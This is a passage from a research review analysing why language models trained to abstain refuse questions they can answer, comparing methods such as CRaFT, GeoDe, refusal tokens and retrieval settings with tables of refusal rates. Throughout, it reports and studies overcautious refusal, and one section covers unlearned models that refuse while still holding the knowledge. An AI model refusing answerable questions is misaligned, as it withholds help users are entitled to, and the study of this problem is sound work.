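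Yang and colleagues balanced the training questions separately for each model, which should reduce differences in refusals between models. Their rates of unnecessary refusal also fell with model size, from 11.43% at 7B to 6.51% at 70B. This makes it more likely that larger models really refuse a smaller share of the questions they could have answered.

### Do conflicting labels cause false abstentions?

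Zhu, Ma and colleagues blame over-refusal on two kinds of conflict in the training data, and designed CRaFT to remove both.

A static conflict occurs when two questions that the model represents similarly have opposite labels. Suppose a model can name the capital of one small country but not that of its neighbour. Training then pushes it to answer one question and refuse the other, and it may end up refusing both.

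To measure this, the researchers take the model's internal representation of each question, a list of numbers from its last hidden layer. They compare representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They then calculate a conflict rate:

Conflict rate = unknown questions with a known question more than 0.97 similar ÷ all unknown questions

CRaFT lowers the conflict rate substantially on MMLU and somewhat on TriviaQA by also considering certainty, meaning how consistent the model's answers are. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning among ten sampled answers. For multiple choice, it depends on how strongly the model favours some options over others. The method keeps the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown questions with the least certain ones.

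The researchers also argue mathematically that a tiny change in a representation can abruptly change the probability of the correct answer, while certainty changes smoothly. But their formula for the probability's gradient implies that the probability changes smoothly too. The label is what changes abruptly, when a question crosses the knowledge threshold. A cut-off based on certainty would produce the same jump, so the lower conflict rate probably comes from discarding the questions in the middle.

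A dynamic conflict arises when a model becomes able to answer a question during training while the target is still "I don't know". To find such questions, CRaFT uses rehearsal training, which fine-tunes the model on about 1,000 questions it already answers correctly with near certainty. This should teach it few new facts. CRaFT then measures again how well the model answers everything else and drops any unknown question on which it improved.

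| Llama 3 8B after rehearsal on 1,000 questions | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with initial correctness below 0.5 | 5,175 | 42,457 |
| Share of these that improved | 69% | 12% |
| Share of the other questions that improved | 13% | 9% |

The 69% is the main evidence for dynamic conflicts, but it overstates how many questions became answerable. On MMLU, correctness is the probability the model gives to the right option, and any increase counts as an improvement, so a question that moves from 10% to 11% counts even though the model would still get it wrong. Rehearsal may also have made the model spread probability more evenly across the options in general, which would raise low probabilities and lower high ones.

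On TriviaQA, the share was about 12% with 200 to 3,000 rehearsal questions and 23% with 8,000. The researchers measured correctness there from ten random samples, so some questions would improve by chance if they sampled again, and they do not report a control for this.

### What happens when researchers remove the conflicts

The ablations test parts of CRaFT separately and give more direct evidence on whether these conflicts cause over-refusal. One version selects questions by certainty without the rehearsal filter, and the other uses the filter but ignores certainty. Each cell gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly, then the percentage refused.

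| Model and test | Standard tuning | Certainty only | Rehearsal filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 41.3 / 40.4 | 45.2 / 34.3 | 38.5 / 45.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 16.2 / 56.2 | 21.2 / 40.0 | 14.6 / 63.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 15.9 | 39.7 / 29.3 | 38.4 / 29.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.8 / 6.1 | 51.4 / 16.3 | 52.5 / 14.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 45.4 / 41.4 | 49.1 / 32.9 | 43.0 / 45.8 |
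| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 17.2 / 57.2 | 22.3 / 36.1 | 15.8 / 60.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 14.5 | 57.5 / 27.2 | 62.1 / 19.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 79.4 / 4.4 | 75.8 / 9.3 | 78.2 / 4.5 |

The rehearsal filter left fewer correct answers and more refusals in all eight comparisons, although refusals hardly changed for Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge. If dynamic conflicts caused much of the over-refusal, removing them should have had the opposite effect.

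On open questions, selecting by certainty raised the share of correct answers by 4 to 5 points and reduced refusals, but on multiple choice it lowered correct answers and at least roughly doubled refusals. The multiple-choice result is hard to reconcile with the theory, because MMLU is where the method clearly reduced the conflict rate.

Even on open questions, the models may only have become more willing to answer. Per 100 questions, Llama 3 gave 3.7 more correct answers and 4.8 more wrong ones on TriviaQA, and 5.1 more correct answers and 16 more wrong ones on Natural Questions. One likely reason is that the training data now paired refusals mainly with questions the model answered inconsistently, so it received less training to refuse questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

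Zhu, Ma and colleagues interpret the ablations as support for both causes because the Truthful Helpfulness Score usually rose, but that score can rise even when false abstentions increase. The experiments show that the choice of training questions changes behaviour, but not that either kind of conflict causes false abstentions.

An and colleagues provide a better test of whether borderline questions in the training data do harm. They compare GeoDe, which leaves out questions near its classifier's dividing line, with Probe-Tuning, a baseline that also takes its labels from a classifier but keeps those questions. Across two models, four question sets and two versions of the classifier, GeoDe had the higher F1 score for answering known questions in 14 of 16 comparisons. For example, with the classifier that reads the end of the answer, Llama 3 scored 52.6 on Natural Questions with GeoDe and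 44.8 with Probe-Tuning.

The higher score supports removing borderline questions from the training data, though the score also rises when a model makes fewer errors. With retrieved documents, however, GeoDe's estimated false abstention rate was mostly higher than that of standard tuning.

There is also an explanation that needs no conflict between labels. In their paper on GRAIT, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues estimate how one training example affects another question:

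Change in loss on the other question ≈ −η × (gradient for the training example · gradient for the other question)

Here η is the learning rate, and the dot multiplies the two gradients term by term and adds the results. If learning to refuse an unknown question changes the parameters in much the same way as learning to refuse a known one, every refusal example makes both refusals more likely. The researchers also assume that the average gradients for refusing and for answering are roughly at right angles, so training on answers does little to cancel the effect. That assumption can only be approximately true, because a model cannot make "I don't know" more probable without making other replies less probable.

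This account fits the results with borrowed labels, where adding refusal examples made models refuse both known and unknown questions more often. It also fits the strong correlation the researchers found between the two effects on MMLU. But the researchers only measured gradients and did not show that changing them lowers the false abstention rate.

### The order of knowledge and safety training

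Developers usually train a model to refuse both harmful requests and questions it cannot answer. In September 2026, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared different orders of these two training stages. The knowledge stage used CRaFT, and the safety stage used FalseReject, which also trains models not to refuse harmless requests. Each cell gives the share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly and the share refused.

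| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.1 / 17.2 | 45.3 / 24.5 | 68.2 / 12.2 |
| Knowledge only | 51.6 / 39.7 | 43.8 / 45.2 | 53.3 / 37.5 |
| Safety only | 48.5 / 32.3 | 39.5 / 40.0 | 45.5 / 41.9 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5 / 30.5 | 44.8 / 43.6 | 67.5 / 23.7 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2 / 49.5 | 41.1 / 43.6 | 43.6 / 44.9 |
| Both mixed together | 37.9 / 47.9 | 40.3 / 41.1 | 42.7 / 41.0 |

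All three models kept more correct answers when knowledge training came first than when the order was reversed. The difference was 15 points for Llama, 24 for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. With knowledge training first, Gemma's correct answers fell by less than one point from its starting model, and its wrong answers fell from 19.6% to 8.8%.

The totals only set limits on the false abstention rates. With safety training first, Llama must have refused at least 20% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Gemma at least 19%. With knowledge training first, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 48% for Llama and from zero to 35% for Gemma.

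The researchers suggest that safety training first suppresses answering in general, and that knowledge training then adds to the effect. Alternatively, the last stage may matter most, with FalseReject's harmless examples restoring some willingness to answer when they come at the end. But that can't be the whole explanation, because safety training followed by knowledge training left fewer correct answers than knowledge training alone.

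Interference between the training stages is plausible because both kinds of refusal involve similar changes in the models' activations. When a prompt that called for refusal replaced an ordinary one, the activations shifted in similar directions for both kinds, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. But the researchers analysed only the starting models and those given knowledge training first, so they did not observe how the reverse order causes the extra refusals.

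### Whether refused answers can still be recovered

When a model refuses a question it used to answer, the answer may still be stored in its parameters, or training may have damaged it. The second pass proposed by Pan, Xu and colleagues would directly test which is true if researchers applied it to known questions. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine related cases.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) studied models trained to forget particular facts. Models trained to say "I don't know" about those facts refused often but retained much of the knowledge, which the study calls "masked knowledge". This training deliberately targeted facts the models knew, whereas ordinary abstention training targets facts they don't know. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to refuse a question while still knowing the answer.

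*DeclineCraft* shows that refusals can track difficulty poorly. On the answerable questions that the 3B Trust-Align model refused, its starting model's accuracy was only about 6 points lower than on all the answerable questions. For the other models and settings in the benchmark, the starting models averaged 65.7% on the refused questions and 68.5% overall. The starting models could therefore answer many of the refused questions, but this doesn't show that the trained models still could.

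Unnecessary refusals were much rarer in a test that did force answers. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions from documents that another agent had found, and to reply "unknown" when the documents did not contain the answer. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, the model got 10.94% right on average, compared with 53.84% of those it chose to answer. But it may be easier for a model to refuse correctly when documents lack the answer than when it has to rely on memory.

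*No Answer Needed* (2025) studied models without special abstention training and found a direction in their internal activations that predicts, before a model replies, whether its answer will be correct. Questions the models answered with "I don't know" scored even lower on this direction than questions they got wrong, which suggests that the models did lack the answers.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) removed the "Unknown" option from questions where models had chosen it. The models answered about 66% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about a third of the answers they had withheld. When asked why they had abstained, they nearly always replied that the question itself was unanswerable.

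*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) studied the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning for a specialist subject makes models stop saying "I don't know" to questions they can't answer. The models could still distinguish these questions from ones they could answer, but their responses no longer showed it. Resetting selected neurons to their earlier values brought back much of the lost behavior with little effect on the specialist task. If abstention training also mainly changes what a model expresses, a similar repair might recover some of the refused answers, but the study did not test this.

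## How the prompt, retrieved text and decision threshold change the rate

A model's false abstention rate can change a lot while its parameters stay the same. Adding ten irrelevant documents to each question raised one R-Tuned model's rate from 11% to 68%. An instruction that allowed "I don't know" made a 7-billion-parameter model with no abstention training abstain on 37% of the questions it knew the answers to, about three times its rate after that training.

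### Prompting without training

Yang and colleagues gave their untrained and trained models the same instruction, which allowed them to say they could not answer. The table compares the untrained models' results on TriviaQA with those after Confidence-Verb training. The d′ values, which describe how well refusals separate unknown questions from known ones, are estimates from the published scores.

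| Model | Over-conservativeness: prompt only | After training | Prudence: prompt only | After training | d′: prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 36.63% | 11.43% | 62.12% | 56.04% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 12.50% | 10.68% | 33.77% | 58.91% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 4.93% | 6.51% | 18.26% | 51.44% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| InternLM-Chat 7B | 23.42% | 15.35% | 34.68% | 56.98% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
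| Baichuan2-Chat 7B | 4.86% | 15.80% | 15.28% | 64.53% | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Three of the five models refused fewer known questions after training than with the prompt alone. All three had rates of at least 12.5% with the prompt alone. The prompt had little effect on the other two models, and training raised their rates.

With the prompt alone, Llama's false abstention rate fell from 37% at 7B to 5% at 70B, but d′ stayed at about 0.7. The larger models refused less often whether or not they knew the answer, and were no better at choosing which questions to refuse. Training roughly doubled d′ at every size. If the trained 70B model refused only 18% of the questions it couldn't answer, as the prompted one did, its false abstention rate would probably be below 1%.

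The rate can also be low because the prompt made the model fail at the task. Qwen-Chat-7B scored 0% on over-conservativeness with the instruction, but its accuracy fell from 44.43% to 1.46% because it no longer gave valid replies.

On other question sets, the prompted 13B model refused fewer questions it could answer than any of the four trained variants did. Its rate was 5.03% on Non-AmbigQA, compared with 9.80 to 24.37% for the trained variants, and 1.5% on PKQA, a set of questions it could surely answer, compared with 3.6 to 9.4%. It also refused fewer of the questions it would have answered wrongly. Its prudence score on Non-AmbigQA was 19.81%, compared with 31 to 65% for the trained variants.

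Cheng and colleagues told Llama-2-7b-chat to reply with just "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. On TriviaQA, 33.06% of its replies were wrong refusals or wrong answers, so the false abstention rate could be as high as 73%. The rate was between 28 and 45% if, as assumed earlier for DPO, the model correctly answered 20 to 50% of the unknown questions it attempted.

The false abstention rate after supervised training was 43%, so this training probably didn't lower it below the rate with the prompt. The training raised the share of unknown questions refused from 54% to 84%. Cheng and colleagues write that both false abstentions and wrong answers decreased, but the published numbers show this only for the two combined, which fell from 33% to 25% of all questions.

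Zhu and colleagues also tested a prompt that allowed the model to answer "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentage of all questions the model answered correctly, then the percentage it refused.

| Model and test | Prompt only | Standard refusal-aware tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 37.0 / 41.3 | 41.3 / 40.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 20.8 / 40.6 | 16.2 / 56.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 36.4 / 24.7 | 44.5 / 15.9 |
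| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 44.4 / 19.9 | 55.8 / 6.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 53.9 / 25.3 | 45.4 / 41.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 31.1 / 30.3 | 17.2 / 57.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 50.0 / 33.0 | 63.9 / 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 65.3 / 20.3 | 79.4 / 4.4 |

The trained models kept more correct answers than the prompted ones in all four multiple-choice comparisons, but in only one of the four comparisons on open questions, Llama 2 on TriviaQA. That comparison is the clearest evidence that training helps a model choose which questions to refuse. The prompted and trained models refused almost the same share of questions, but the trained model gave 4.3 points more correct answers and 3.4 points fewer wrong ones.

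The prompt worked especially badly for Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge. Correct answers fell by 15.3 points and wrong answers by only 5.1. If every lost answer became a refusal, the false abstention rate was about 19%. After training, the model refused so few questions that its false abstention rate could not exceed 5.5%.

### Refusals that depend on the instruction

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained model still refuses when the prompt no longer includes an instruction to do so. Their reward for short answers was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. In the main experiments, the trained models handled 74 to 97% of unanswerable questions correctly.

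For a separate test, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

The model may have learned to treat the instruction as the signal to refuse. Without the instruction, it may also have refused too rarely for the reward to reinforce refusals, as happened with Granite on maths problems. Wang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

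The test included only unanswerable questions, so the result isn't a false abstention rate. If the model also stopped refusing questions it could answer when the instruction was removed, its false abstention rate without the instruction would be zero. The same model would then look overcautious with the instruction and unable to abstain without it.

Some trained models refuse even without the instruction. The supervised model from Cheng and colleagues refused 65% of TriviaQA questions when the prompt contained only the question. Yang and colleagues, however, used their instruction in training and in all tests except those of general tasks such as summarising and creative writing, so the 11.43% for their 7B model might be quite different without it.

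A developer who uses such a model with a different prompt from the one tested can't rely on the published rate. Wang and colleagues recommend putting an explicit refusal instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. This should preserve the useful refusals, but it may also preserve the false ones. Asking questions the model can answer, both with and without the instruction, would show how much the instruction affects the rate.

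### Irrelevant documents

Many applications search for documents and add them to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (released September 2025, published at AAAI 2026) tested what happens when the search finds nothing useful. The researchers chose irrelevant documents that resembled the question in wording and meaning, which made them hard to dismiss.

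The researchers sorted questions into four levels of knowledge, using 16 sampled answers and one reply at temperature 0. They counted the top two levels as known. They call the false abstention rate the "over-refusal rate". The published percentages for Qwen2.5-7B imply 300 test questions, of which 152 were known.

One study compared R-Tuning, which used no documents in training, with four versions of in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents into the training prompts. The first version used only irrelevant documents, and the target was "I don't know" if the model didn't already know the answer. The second used relevant documents and the third used both kinds together, and in both versions the target was always the correct answer. The fourth combined the examples from the first and third.

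Each cell gives the over-refusal rate, then the share of all questions answered correctly.

| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 40.0% | 35.5% / 10.7% | 0% / 86.3% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% / 32.0% | 67.8% / 8.3% | 6.6% / 79.3% |
| In-context, irrelevant only | 3.9% / 40.3% | 27.0% / 33.3% | 17.1% / 64.3% |
| In-context, relevant only | 0% / 44.3% | 0% / 40.0% | 0% / 82.7% |
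| In-context, both kinds | 0% / 44.0% | 0% / 43.0% | 0% / 82.0% |
| In-context, combined | 0% / 40.7% | 2.0% / 41.0% | 0% / 82.7% |

With only 152 known questions, the sampling error on the larger rates is 7 or 8 percentage points either way. Irrelevant documents change the rates of the untrained and R-Tuned models by far more than that.

Given ten irrelevant documents, the untrained model refused questions at almost the same rate whether or not it knew the answer: 36% (54 of 152) when it did and 37% (55 of 148) when it didn't. The R-Tuned model refused 68% and 76%, respectively. The difference was larger after in-context training on irrelevant documents, when the model refused 27% of the questions it knew and 58% of those it didn't.

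The harm also included wrong answers. When the untrained model had only irrelevant documents, it still answered 64% of the questions, but only 17% of those answers were correct.

The models trained with relevant documents, alone or together with irrelevant ones, have zeros in the table only because they never refused any question. With ten irrelevant documents, they gave wrong answers to 57 to 60% of the questions.

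Models with better refusal scores were not reliably more accurate. When given one relevant document, the model trained only on irrelevant documents had the best F1 score for refusals but the fewest correct answers. It refused 23% of all questions even though a document contained the answer. According to the study, refusal scores are hard to interpret in this setting because questions that the document made answerable were not relabeled.

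The study's overall accuracy, like the truthful rate, counts justified refusals as well as correct answers. With ten irrelevant documents, R-Tuning raised overall accuracy from 29.0% to 45.7%, although the share of correct answers fell from 10.7% to 8.3%.

Better refusal did not always mean better calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, where lower is better. With ten irrelevant documents, the model trained on both kinds of document never refused, but it had the best Brier score, 0.189. The model trained only on irrelevant documents had the best refusal score but a Brier score of 0.216. R-Tuning's Brier score was 0.408, worse than the untrained model's 0.325.

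### Choosing the threshold after training

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, describe a way to change how often a model refuses without retraining it. During supervised training, every reply begins with a marker that labels it as a refusal or an answer. At test time, if the model's probability for the refusal marker exceeds a threshold, the program inserts that marker and the model continues from there. A lower threshold produces more refusals.

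Suppose an invented model gives these probabilities of refusal, and always does what the marker indicates:

- **Ten known questions:** 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85
- **Ten unknown questions:** 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99

| Threshold T | False abstention rate | Unknown questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 90% |
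| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 30% |

All five rows describe the same trained model. Plotting the two rates against each other for every threshold gives a curve, and a study that reports one rate gives one point on it. If two studies reported 40% and 10%, the difference could come entirely from the threshold.

The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unknown question has a higher refusal probability than a randomly chosen known one. In the example, this is true of 88 of the 100 possible pairs, so the area is 0.88. Refusing at random would give 0.5.

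A similar calculation can be done for a real model, the supervised one from Cheng and colleagues, which refused 84% of unknown questions and had a false abstention rate of 43%. If its uncertainty follows the normal distributions that d′ assumes, changing the threshold so that it refused 70% of unknown questions would lower its false abstention rate to about 26%. Refusing 50% of them would lower it to about 12%.

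Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with the markers and tested it on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 it should answer. With ordinary sampling, it refused 13.3% of the requests it should have answered. A threshold of 0.1 raised that rate to 22.8%, and raised the refusal rate on incomplete questions, which it should refuse, from 90.7% to 95.0%. These figures are not false abstention rates, because the test includes unsafe requests and its labels don't depend on what the starting model knew.

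The markers don't fully control the reply. Of the 323 replies that began with the answer marker, 46 were still refusals. Some false abstentions might therefore remain even if the threshold is set so that the refusal marker is never used.

Separate markers for different kinds of refusal give finer control. Jain and colleagues used five markers and set a threshold of 0.1 for two of them. Refusals in those two categories rose by 5 and 8 points, while refusals of requests the model should answer rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A developer could use the same approach to change how often a model refuses for lack of knowledge without making it less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

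Training data affects which trade-offs between correct and unnecessary refusals a threshold can select. When Jain and colleagues added answerable requests that resembled the ones to refuse to the training data, refusals of requests the model should answer fell from 32.9% to 13.3% with ordinary sampling, while refusals of incomplete questions fell only from 96.4% to 90.7%. In another experiment, a model trained to refuse only questions about recent or undated events also began to refuse about 15% of TriviaQA questions. Adding answerable questions about dated events to the training data prevented this.

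Thresholds also work without special markers. In the retrieval study, the researchers measured a model's uncertainty by how much its sampled answers disagreed, and withheld the answer if uncertainty was too high. The model trained only on relevant documents had never refused a question. With this threshold and ten irrelevant documents, it refused 24.3% of the questions it could have answered, but overall accuracy rose from 40.0% to 68.3%.

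A second version also measured how uncertain the model was without the documents and how much the documents changed that uncertainty. It applied the refusal threshold only if the model seemed not to know the answer. This lowered the false abstention rate to 10.6% and raised overall accuracy slightly, to 69.7%. The researchers chose the thresholds on separate development questions and published one result for each method, so the results don't show how false abstention and accuracy vary with the threshold.

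Some studies report results at several settings. Jain and colleagues plot correct and mistaken refusals over a range of thresholds. Cheng and colleagues plot correct answers and correct refusals for their hindsight relabelling model at different confidence levels. A confidence level of 0.1 is meant to make the model as cautious as a knowledge threshold of 1.0 would, and a level of 1.0 as cautious as a threshold of 0.1 would.

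A comparison of two methods can be fair without a whole curve if both answer the same number of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with its starting models this way.
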